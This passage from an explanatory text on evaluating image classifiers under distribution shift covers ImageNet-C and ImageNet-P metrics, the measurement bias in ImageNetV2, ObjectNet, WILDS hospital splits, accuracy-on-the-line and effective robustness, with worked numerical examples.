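| Average error on ImageNet-C | 78.9% | 61.0% |
| Increase in error | 35.4 points | 37.1 points |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 37% | 51% |
| mCE | 100 | 76.7 |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 105.0 |

ResNet-50 has a much better mCE than AlexNet, but corruption lowers its accuracy slightly more. It does better on corrupted images because it was already 19.6 points more accurate on clean ones. In the extreme case of elastic distortion, ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet (about 55% against 65%), but its error rate has risen by 31 points from its level on clean images, while AlexNet's has risen by only 21. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

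That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. AlexNet had only 56.5 points of accuracy to lose, and under heavy noise it lost nearly all of them. ResNet-50 does better when the loss is measured as a proportion, because it keeps about half of its clean accuracy while AlexNet keeps little more than a third. A hospital choosing between the two would want ResNet-50 in any case, because it gives more correct answers on both clean and damaged images. The relative score is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a new design is more robust to damage or just more accurate overall.

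Some networks of the same period did improve on both mCE and relative mCE. DenseNet-121 had a clean error of 25.6%, slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but its mCE was 73.4 and its relative mCE was 92.8. ResNeXt-101, a large network, had a clean error of 21.0%, an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

Testing on many kinds of corruption also showed that removing noise, which helps on noisy images, can make the overall result worse. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a standard noise-removal program on the images before ResNet-50 classified them, the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They attributed this to the program also removing fine detail from images that had no noise, which increased errors on the other corruptions more than it reduced errors on noise.

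### ImageNet-P and flip probability

ImageNet-P measures prediction stability under changes much milder than those in ImageNet-C. It turns each validation image into a sequence of more than 30 frames. In one sequence the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame, and in others it gradually rotates, tilts, changes size or becomes brighter. ImageNet-P covers ten types of change, including two kinds of noise.

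The flip probability is the share of comparisons in which the model's answer changes. For gradual changes, testers compare each frame with the one before it. For noise, they compare each noisy frame with the clean original, because noisy frames have no natural order. With m sequences of n frames each, the formula for a gradual change is

FP = (number of frames whose answer differs from the previous frame's) / ( m(n − 1) ).

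ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, had a flip probability of 15.6% for changes in size. This means its answer changed between four and five times on average in a sequence with 30 steps, although neighbouring frames look almost the same. A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten types. ResNet-50 had a mean flip rate of 58.0, with AlexNet again set at 100.

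Models can rank differently on the two test sets. The network VGG-19 had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8). Two measures of stability can also give conflicting results. When Hendrycks and Dietterich tested VGG-19 with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network during training, its mean flip rate was slightly better, at 65.1, but its list of the five most likely answers changed more than without it. Whether this version counts as more stable depends on whether an application uses only the top answer or all five.

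### Following each image through the test

In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort a classifier's results on images and their damaged copies into five response states. They do not claim to have invented this division, but it shows what accuracy and flip probability each leave out.

| Response state | Original | Damaged copy | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
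| Retained correctness (k) | right | right | 700 |
| Harmful flip (h) | right | wrong | 60 |
| Correction (r) | wrong | right | 50 |
| Changed error (w) | wrong | wrong, with a different answer | 40 |
| Persistent error (s) | wrong | wrong, with the same answer | 150 |

Clean accuracy is (k + h)/1,000, or 76%, and accuracy on the damaged copies is (k + r)/1,000, or 75%. The drop is (h − r)/1,000, or only one percentage point, because the 50 corrections offset most of the 60 harmful flips. But the share of changed answers is (h + r + w)/1,000, or 15%.

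The one-point drop is also weak evidence that the damage reduces accuracy. Only the 110 images whose predictions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right are relevant. If both changes were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 50 would occur about 40% of the time.

If the tester publishes only the two accuracies, the number of harmful flips could be anywhere from 10 to 250. Publishing the 15% change rate as well narrows the range to between 10 and 80. Wei and colleagues point out that these three figures still leave one quantity undetermined. Adding any one of the five counts would remove the ambiguity.

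Even all five counts may not be enough to evaluate a system that acts only on confident answers. Suppose a clinic accepts its classifier's diagnosis if the stated probability is at least 0.8 and otherwise sends the photograph to a dermatologist. For two photographs of melanomas, the classifier gives "melanoma" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. For the damaged copies, these fall to 0.6 and 0.2, so the second copy is classified as "benign" with a probability of 0.8.

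If the first photograph went from 0.9 to 0.6, its diagnosis is still right, but the clinic now refers it to a dermatologist. The clinic accepts a diagnosis of "benign" for the second photograph, which it would have referred without the damage. If the first photograph instead went from 0.9 to 0.2, the damage made the clinic miss a melanoma it would have caught. Both cases have one retained correct answer and one harmful flip, so the counts are identical.

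Wei and colleagues calculated how much such ambiguity remained in the results of 44 classifiers. One quantity they examined was the share of images that were still classified correctly but dropped below the acceptance threshold. Knowing how many images of each class were classified correctly both times narrowed the possible range of this share by only 14% to 31% on average. A tester who needs this figure should keep the two results for each image together. These paired records also helped Wei and colleagues choose which images to recapture with a real camera.

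### Equal weights and real frequencies

The mCE is a plain average of the 15 corruption errors, so frosted glass counts as much as a change in brightness. Ideally, common kinds of damage would count for more than rare ones. The weighting matters because a model's error rate varies widely between types of damage. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 32% of images with altered brightness and 77% of those with impulse noise.

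Weighting the corruptions differently can also change which model ranks higher. VGG-19 with batch normalization has a better mCE than ResNet-18 (81.6 against 84.7), but it makes more errors under frosted glass blur, elastic distortion and pixelation. ResNet-18 is therefore the better choice for a user whose images are mostly pixelated.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives some types of corruption more weight than others. If a model's error rate on brightness falls by one percentage point, its corruption error for that type falls by 1.8 points, because AlexNet's error there is only 56.5%. The same improvement on impulse noise lowers the corruption error by 1.1 points. In the relative version, the reductions are 7.7 points for brightness and 2.0 for impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline would do, even an imaginary one that is always wrong, but a different baseline would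 change these weights and could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

Mild damage is probably more common than severe damage in most settings. *RobustCLEVR* (2023), a benchmark for models that divide an image into separate objects, replaced an even spread of severities with one in which mild damage was common and severe damage rare. Scores generally rose for one corruption and fell for others, and the models' relative performance also changed.

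At the highest severity, an image may be so damaged that nobody could recognize what is in it, and a wrong answer then doesn't show a lack of robustness. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representations of images, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. ImageNet-C counts these images the same as the rest, so part of the error it records may be unavoidable.

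### Corruptions that test the same weakness

Some of the 15 corruption types overlap. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured how much training a network on one corruption also protects it against another.

They first define a robustness score R, the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps under a given corruption. To compare corruptions c1 and c2, they train three copies of one network: a standard copy on clean images, a copy m1 that also sees images damaged by c1, and a copy m2 that also sees images damaged by c2. The overlapping score is

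O = max{ 0, ½ [ (R of m1 on c2 − R of standard on c2) / (R of m2 on c2 − R of standard on c2) + the same ratio with c1 and c2 exchanged ] }.

Suppose the standard copy keeps 40% of its accuracy under c2, m2 keeps 80% and m1 keeps 70%. Training on c1 then adds 30 points, compared with 40 for training on c2 itself, a ratio of 0.75. If the ratio in the other direction is 0.65, the overlapping score is their average, 0.70. A score of 1 means that training on either corruption protects equally well against both, and 0 means that neither helps with the other.

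Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using a tenth of ImageNet's classes. Two network designs gave similar results. The noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, all of which damage fine texture, overlapped considerably. A method that helps with one of them is likely to help with several, and each gain counts separately toward the mCE.

To see the effect, they split the benchmark into two groups, one with the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation, and the other with the remaining seven types. They then tested versions of ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained to be more robust. One, trained with adversarial noise, improved on the standard network by 21 points in the first group but only 5 in the second. Another, trained with AugMix on mixtures of altered images, improved by 15 points in the first group and 8 in the second.

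When all 15 types are weighted equally, the network trained on adversarial noise does better than AugMix, with a mean of about 64 against 66. If the eight types in the first group counted as a single corruption, AugMix would do better, with about 65 against 67. Treating them as one is an extreme assumption, since they overlap only in part, but it shows that the ranking depends on how many similar corruptions the designers included.

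A benchmark can also miss a weakness. Laugros and colleagues found two simple kinds of damage that had no overlap with any ImageNet-C corruption. One adds a border of uniform brightness around the image, and the other covers part of the image with a uniform square. Three of the four more robust networks did worse than the standard ResNet-50 on both.

The 75 conditions of ImageNet-C provide much less independent evidence than 75 separate tests would, because they include each corruption type at five severities. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026), a paper on adapting models during testing, warns against treating these severities as independent observations. When it estimates uncertainty, it resamples whole corruption types with all their severities.

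### Is higher severity always harder?

Corruption benchmarks usually assume that images become harder for a model as the visible damage increases. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested this assumption on vision-language models, which take an image and a question as input and answer in words. It used 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. The main averages cover nine of them, excluding two versions that reason at length before answering.

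The benchmark has 49 kinds of image change. Of these, 42 come in low, medium and high severity, and seven, such as turning the picture upside down, are either on or off. That makes 133 settings. The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly test perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which require specialist knowledge and reasoning.

On MMBench, low-severity glass blur lowered the nine models' accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while high-severity darkening lowered it by 1.6. (A separate breakdown gives a loss of 4.0 points for the Qwen models under the same darkening, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.6, but those models also lost more under low-severity glass blur, at 7.0 points.) "Low" and "high" therefore do not mean the same for different kinds of damage. Whether higher severity causes a larger loss within a single kind of damage also varies, as these losses on MMBench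 show.

| Damage | Qwen3-VL: low / medium / high | InternVL3.5: low / medium / high |
|---|---|---|
| Enlargement by interpolation | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

For most of these, the loss grows with severity, but for glass blur it shrinks. The severity scale may explain this. Glass blur usually moves neighbouring pixels at random as well as blurring them, but the only setting Saxena and colleagues list for it is blur strength. If the pixels move equally far at every level, stronger blur could smooth out the disorder and make the picture easier to read.

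Saxena and colleagues counted a violation whenever a model lost more accuracy at low severity than at medium, or more at medium than at high. This happened in 30.2% of the combinations of model and damage on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. If severity had no effect, the three losses would fall in random order and the rate would be about 83%, since only one of the six possible orders has no violation. Both measured rates are lower, so severity does predict difficulty, but not reliably.

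Some of the violations probably mean little. At low severity, about 80% of the combinations on MMBench lower a model's score by no more than one point, and a difference of a single question is enough to reverse the order. Saxena and colleagues fixed the random elements of the damage, so a repeat run would give the same result, but a different sample of questions might not. The problem is greater on MMMU-Pro, where damage to the image can affect scores less. Removing the image lowers scores there by only 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench.

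Their counts of harmful flips and corrections show the same difference. At high severity on MMBench, 6.3% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right. On MMMU-Pro, the figures were 4.5% and 2.8%, so corrections offset more of the harm in overall accuracy. For the smallest Qwen model, corrections outnumbered harmful flips on MMMU-Pro. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a related pattern, in which rising severity did more harm to answers that had been right and moved some wrong ones towards the correct option. The paper attributes this to unstable predictions rather than any real benefit from the damage.

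As with AlexNet and ResNet-50, higher clean accuracy can give one of these models a better mCE than another even when damage affects it more. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL3.5-8B has an mCE of 89.1, against 100 for the baseline, Molmo2-8B, but its clean accuracy is also higher, at 41.0% against 31.2%. Across the 133 settings, damage removed on average 16.5% of the accuracy that InternVL3.5-8B gained from seeing the image, and only 1.0% of what Molmo2-8B gained.

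## How can a test set show what happens when real data change?

ImageNet-C uses computer programs to damage images, so it can only show how a model handles changes that someone thought to program. To learn what happens when real data change, testers need examples from a different source. They can repeat the original collection, control the conditions in which people take the pictures, or hold back all the data from one hospital, region or period for testing. They then measure shifted accuracy, the share of correct answers on the new data. When comparing models, testers need to account for clean accuracy, because a model with higher clean accuracy usually has higher shifted accuracy too.

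### Repeating the original collection

If a benchmark's creators documented how they built it, others can follow the same steps to collect a second test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* and called the result ImageNetV2. They took photographs from Flickr, which ImageNet's creators had also used, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class, such as "goldfish".

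At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. Images with a high selection frequency tend to be easy to recognize. To make the new test set as difficult as the old one, Recht and colleagues also showed the workers some original ImageNet images and estimated how selection frequencies were distributed in each class. They then drew 10,000 new images, ten per class, to match those distributions.

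Every model they tested was less accurate on the new images.

| Model | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, the most accurate model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors, a method older than deep networks | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Another possible cause was overfitting to the test set. For almost a decade, researchers had kept the designs that scored well on the same ImageNet images, and some of those designs might have suited only those images. In that case, later models, which had been through more rounds of selection, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. But each point gained on the old images came with a gain of about 1.1 points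 on the new ones, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues note that overfitting could still have caused a similar drop in every model, but they conclude that the new images were slightly harder.

Small choices in how the images were selected had a large effect on accuracy. Recht and colleagues built a second test set from the same pool of photographs, using images with a selection frequency of at least 70%, and average accuracy was only 3.2 points lower than on the original test set. On a third set, made up of the ten most often selected images in each class, it was 2.1 points higher than on the original. Average accuracy varied by almost 14 points between the three new sets, even though the researchers had checked all of them for wrong labels.

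### How measurement error made ImageNetV2 harder

Much of the drop came from the step meant to make the two test sets equally difficult. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that random error in the selection frequencies made the new images harder on average, even though each measurement was unbiased.

Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select an image. Suppose that every image is either hard, with a true selection frequency of 50%, or easy, with one of 90%. Among the unfiltered Flickr photographs 80% are hard, but in ImageNet, whose creators had already removed most confusing images, only 20% are. Now take an image that seven of ten workers selected. A hard image gets exactly seven votes 11.7% of the time and an easy one 5.7% of the time. Combining these rates with the shares of hard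 and easy images gives

- for a Flickr photograph, an 89% chance of being hard and an average true frequency of 54%;
- for an ImageNet photograph, a 34% chance of being hard and an average true frequency of 76%.

The procedure matches the two images because they have the same measured frequency, but the Flickr image is probably harder. Most Flickr images with seven votes are hard ones that happened to get more votes than they usually would.

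Engstrom and colleagues also derive the size of the effect in a simple model. The true frequencies of the Flickr images follow a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters α and β, and those of ImageNet follow one with parameters α + 1 and β. With n workers per image, the matched test set has the distribution

n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × unfiltered Flickr.

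With ten workers and α = β = 2, it is as difficult as a mixture of 71% ImageNet images and 29% unfiltered ones. More workers would reduce the unfiltered share, but no finite number would remove it.

The problem was not visible in the original measurements. Engstrom and colleagues compare it to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of trick coins that always land heads. After ten flips of each coin, about one fair coin in a thousand has landed heads every time, and only new flips would distinguish these coins from trick coins. In Recht and colleagues' data, the average selection frequency was 71% for ImageNet and 73% for ImageNetV2. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each image, the averages were 85.2% and 80.7%. They attribute the rise in both figures to stricter screening of workers, but ImageNetV2 was now clearly the harder set.

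To estimate how much of the accuracy drop this explains, they reweighted the ImageNetV2 images so that their selection frequencies matched those of ImageNet. When they used the new measurements directly, the average drop fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. But measurements from 40 workers still contain some random error, so some of the original bias remained. They then modeled the true frequencies behind the measurements, which reduced the estimated drop to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

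The correction also weakens Recht and colleagues' argument that later models have an extra advantage on the new images. In Engstrom and colleagues' data, it lowers the gain on new images per point gained on old ones from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09), so the advantage is no longer clear. There is still no sign of the diminishing returns that overfitting would produce. The remaining 3.6-point drop in accuracy could be a real effect of the new data or a further bias. One possible source of bias is that both the original and the recent workers approved ImageNet's images, while only the recent workers approved those in ImageNetV2.

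### Controlling how people take the pictures

Collecting a test set again in the same way reproduces the habits of the people who post photographs. Most pictures of chairs on the web show an upright chair in a room, so a classifier can use the room as a clue. Barbu and colleagues built *ObjectNet* (2019) to remove such clues. Workers photographed household objects with randomly assigned backgrounds, rotations and camera viewpoints. A bathroom is then no more likely to appear behind a hairdryer than behind a hammer, so it doesn't help a model tell them apart.

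ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 classes, of which 113 also occur in ImageNet. On these shared classes, models trained on ImageNet performed 40–45% worse than on ImageNet itself. The licence forbids developers to fine-tune models on the images, so ObjectNet remains a test of unfamiliar conditions. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the shared classes have 18,574 images, and the objects are indoor things that are easy to move and neither fragile nor dangerous. Success on ObjectNet is therefore little evidence that a model can recognise animals or vehicles in unfamiliar conditions.

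Later critics attributed part of the drop to how the models were tested. A reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), criticises Barbu and colleagues for giving the models whole scenes with several objects instead of only the part of the picture with the labelled object. If the labelled object is a teapot and the model names the chair next to it, the test counts an error. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) recommends labelling every object in each image and accepting any of them as an answer, but still calls ObjectNet a great platform for realistic tests. A news article, Neurohive's *ObjectNet*, describes the objects as mostly centred and unobstructed, which would make the pictures easier than ImageNet's in that respect. This is compatible with the reanalysis, because a centred object can still have others around it.

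ObjectNet also uses different objects from ImageNet, so its score mixes the effect of a new chair with the effect of a new angle. Photographing existing images again avoids this, because each new photograph has the same content and label as its original and only the capture differs. Wei and colleagues tested their 44 classifiers on two collections made this way from the same 1,000 ImageNet images. One contains photographs of the images on a screen, taken under 54 conditions, and the other contains photographs of prints, taken under 162. They called a condition mild if the classifiers' average accuracy was at least 40% and extreme if it was below 20%.

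### Splitting by hospital, place or time

Many datasets already contain the kind of change a tester wants to study. If the records show where and when each example was collected, the tester can train a model on some places or periods and test it on others. *WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets split in this way. One contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with test photographs taken at places that are not in the training data. Another contains satellite images, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018. The main score for the satellite dataset is accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst.

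In Camelyon17-WILDS, the training and test images come from different hospitals. The images are patches of 96 × 96 pixels, cut from digital slides of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. The tissue came from patients whose breast cancer might have spread. A model must decide whether each patch contains tumour tissue. Half of the patches do, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

The hospitals probably differ mainly in how they stain tissue. Tissue is almost transparent, so laboratories dye it before examining it, and the strength of the colour depends on the dyes and the procedure. An invented example shows how this can affect a classifier. On a darkness scale from 0 to 1, healthy patches at the training hospitals average 0.4 and tumour patches 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.06. A classifier that labels patches darker than 0.5 as tumour is right 95% of the time.

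The new hospital uses more dye, which adds 0.2 to every patch. Tumour patches now average 0.8, and the classifier recognizes almost all of them. But healthy patches average 0.6, and it calls 95% of them tumours, so its accuracy falls to 52%. A second classifier that judged only the shape of the cells could have the same 95% accuracy at the training hospitals and keep it at the new one. Nobody could tell the two classifiers apart using only data from the training hospitals.

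Real models vary almost as much. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many neural networks and simpler models on Camelyon17-WILDS. Among those with about 95% clean accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. The range remained wide when they averaged ten runs of each model, so luck in individual training runs does not fully explain it. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet did not make clean accuracy a better predictor of accuracy at the new hospital.

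Part of the cause may be that many patches come from the same slide and so are similar. Miller and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10 by replacing varied images with altered copies of a few. This increased the variation in accuracy on shifted data much more when done in the test set than in the training set. A hundred patches from one slide therefore provide much less evidence than a hundred from different patients. Similarly, a test at one new hospital shows how well a model performs with that hospital's staining, and the result at the next hospital may be very different.

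### The line between clean and shifted accuracy

For many other shifts, a model's clean accuracy predicts its shifted accuracy very well. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its clean accuracy. The points often lay close to a straight line. Changing a model's design, length of training or amount of training data changed both accuracies but kept the model close to the same line.

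| Shift | Number of models | Fit of the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, a repeated collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years and worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |

R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

Miller and colleagues did not plot percentages directly. They converted each accuracy a to Φ⁻¹(a), the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The ImageNetV2 results show why this helps. Recht and colleagues' line in ordinary percentages is

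new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

It predicts 66.7% for ResNet-152, which scored 67.0%, but only 18.8% for Fisher vectors, which scored 24.1%. On the converted scale, a line through just PNASNet and AlexNet predicts 25.3% for Fisher vectors, which is much closer.

Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that would produce such a line. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ). This is the chance that a standard normal variable Z is less than s − τ, or in other words that Z + τ is less than s. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, then Z + τ is also normal, with mean m and variance 1 + v. The classifier's accuracy on the test set is therefore

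a = Φ( (s − m) / √(1 + v) ), so that Φ⁻¹(a) = (s − m) / √(1 + v).

On any test set, Φ⁻¹(a) rises in a straight line with skill. Plotting one test set against another then also gives a straight line.

Suppose that v = 1 on both test sets and the new images are harder by 0.5. The converted accuracy of every classifier then falls by 0.5/√2, or 0.35. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy drops to 90%, one with 80% drops to 69%, and one with 50% drops to 36%. The better classifiers lose fewer points even though none is more resistant to the shift, so a small drop alone is weak evidence of robustness.

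### Effective robustness

To separate robustness from general accuracy, testers can ask whether a model does better on the new data than its clean accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues introduced this measure, effective robustness, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). A tester first fits a line to a group of ordinary models and then calculates

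effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy),

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with clean accuracy x. A common choice for the scale is the logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. It has almost the same effect as Φ⁻¹. The line is then

logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b,

and the tester estimates w and b from the ordinary models.

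Suppose w = 1 and b = −0.6, so the line predicts that the shift will divide a model's odds of a correct answer by 1.82. Model A has a clean accuracy of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Its predicted odds on the new data are 2.2 to 1, or an accuracy of 68.7%. If A scores 68%, its effective robustness is −0.7 points. Model B has a clean accuracy of 70% and a predicted accuracy of 56.2%. If B scores 62%, its effective robustness is 5.8 points.

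B resists the shift better, but A gives more correct answers on both kinds of data, so the choice between them depends on the purpose, as it did with AlexNet and ResNet-50. The measure also depends on which ordinary models are used to fit the line, and it is not very informative if their results do not lie close to a line.

### Where the line fails or reverses

On Camelyon17-WILDS, models' accuracies on the original and shifted data do not follow a line, so there is no line to compare a new model with. Recht and colleagues' simple model helps to explain this. It gives each image a single difficulty and each classifier a single skill level, which assumes that the same images are hard for every classifier. That assumption fails when one classifier relies on colour and another on shape, because different images are hard for each.

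Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images also breaks the pattern, with an R² of 0.44. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so images differ mostly in their large smooth areas and little in their fine detail. Ordinary Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale, so it hides fine detail while barely changing the large areas. It therefore does most harm to the models that rely on detail, which cannot be identified from their clean accuracy. When Miller and colleagues tested this explanation using noise with the same balance of large-scale and fine variation as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. Their theory also implies that the line should disappear if someone who knows the models chooses the shift to harm them.

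Extra training data can move models to a different line. On the wildlife photographs, networks first trained on ImageNet followed one line and networks trained only on the wildlife data followed another. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied camera angles helped the first group handle new viewpoints. This would help less with the satellite images, which are all taken from directly above, and on those images both groups followed the same line.

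Models with the highest clean accuracy can even do worst on the new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can be caused by noisy data together with nuisance features, which are parts of the input that have no bearing on the correct label. A flexible model can use nuisance features to memorize training examples with wrong labels, and it may then fail when those features change. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the error of linear classifiers under such a shift.

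Shortcuts can have the same effect. Suppose doctors at one clinic usually lay a ruler beside moles they suspect are melanomas. A classifier that uses only the mole is 80% accurate at this clinic and at others. One that also uses the ruler is 90% accurate at the first clinic but only 60% accurate at a clinic where every photograph includes a ruler. Developers who compare the two by clean accuracy at the first clinic will choose the one that uses the ruler, although it is less accurate at the other clinic.

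### Models trained on different data

Measuring effective robustness requires a model's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on test data from the same source as its training data. Two models trained on different sources therefore have no common baseline. Suppose classifier A is trained on data from clinic 1 and classifier B on data from clinic 2, and both are 80% accurate at clinic 3. At clinic 1, A scores 90% and B 84%, while at clinic 2, A scores 84% and B 90%. B looks more robust if clinic 1 is the baseline, because its accuracy falls by four points at clinic 3 and A's falls by ten. Using clinic 2 as the baseline reverses these drops and makes A look more robust.

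In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found this reversal in real models. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned images, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted data. The YFCC models were trained with the method of CLIP, a system that learns to match pictures with text. When the baseline was accuracy on ImageNet, the YFCC models mostly had higher effective robustness. When it was accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet models mostly did. Each group looked more robust when the baseline came from the other group's training source, because its lower accuracy on that baseline also lowered the accuracy predicted for it on the shifted data.

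Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both clean accuracies at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two clean test sets, the prediction β(x, y) satisfies

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b,

which describes a plane where the earlier formula described a line. To estimate it, they trained models on each dataset and on mixtures of the two. In a comparison of 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or both, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2 with CIFAR-10 as the only baseline. With both baselines, this fell to 0.6 points. The plane's average prediction error was also smaller, at 0.95 points compared with 2.22.

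Earlier work measured effective robustness against ImageNet alone and found it unusually high for CLIP and similar models. Shi and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks when the baseline also includes data like those the models were trained on. But their method needs a clean test set for every training source and many additional models to fit the baseline. Outsiders cannot build the matching test set for a model trained on an undisclosed mixture of web pages.

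### Models with little to lose

Some tests measure robustness as the share of its performance that a model keeps when the data change. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, object that a model may lose little performance only because it performed poorly to begin with. They work on trajectory prediction, in which a model forecasts the movements of road users from their recent motion and a map. Their benchmark, released in August 2026, splits about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes in three ways. The first split holds back for testing the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users and removes those users, which should not affect the forecast. The second holds back the most safety-critical scenes, and the third holds back scenes with unusual road layouts.

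Each model gets separate scores for quality and stability. Both scores divide the errors of a reference model by those of the model under test, so a value above 1 means that the tested model has smaller errors. For each error measure, Navarro and colleagues calculate this ratio on familiar scenes and on held-back scenes. The score is the average over all measures of

√( ratio on familiar scenes × ratio on held-back scenes ).

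The reference for quality is a small, naive model whose only input is the car's own past path. The reference for stability is a model with the same design as the tested one, trained and tested on a random split with no shift. The table shows each model's average over the three benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
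| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model is the most stable and by far the least accurate. Its advantage in stability comes mainly from the unusual road layouts, many of which are long straight roads where the car's past path predicts its future path well. The best of its six forecasts missed the car's final position by an average of 10.7 metres in the test without a shift and 7.7 metres on the unusual layouts. Wayformer's error rose from 2.3 to 2.9 metres, so it was less stable but still much more accurate.

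AutoBot's collision rate also rose proportionally more than Wayformer's in the safety-critical scenes, but remained lower. The share of AutoBot's forecasts that came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path rose by almost half, from 2.2% to 3.2%, while Wayformer's rose by about a quarter, from 5.2% to 6.6%.

The stability score can also hide a drop in accuracy. Wayformer has a stability of 1.03 on the safety-critical split, which suggests that the shift did it no harm, but its final-position error was 11% higher on the held-back dangerous scenes than on the familiar ones. The familiar scenes are easier than those in a random split because the dangerous ones have been removed, and Wayformer's small errors on the familiar scenes outweigh its larger errors on the held-back ones. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per benchmark and attribute all differences to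 the shift. Random variation between training runs could explain some of these differences, especially where two stability scores are only a few hundredths apart.

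## How can a test set hold enough rare cases and still reflect real-world frequencies?

Testers can collect rare cases separately, measure accuracy on each kind of case, and weight the results by how often each kind occurs in use. A random sample of real use has the right proportions but contains very few edge cases, which are rare or extreme inputs that the system should still handle. Testing only on edge cases gives a far higher error rate than ordinary use does. Weighting works only if testers know the real frequencies, and the search for rare cases can itself distort the results.

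### What a random sample can show

Suppose that one in 10,000 photographs sent to a skin-lesion classifier shows a melanoma on tattooed skin. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 photographs contains no such case is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. A sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one, but one case is too few to estimate the classifier's accuracy on such photographs. The tester would need about a million random photographs to collect 100 of them.

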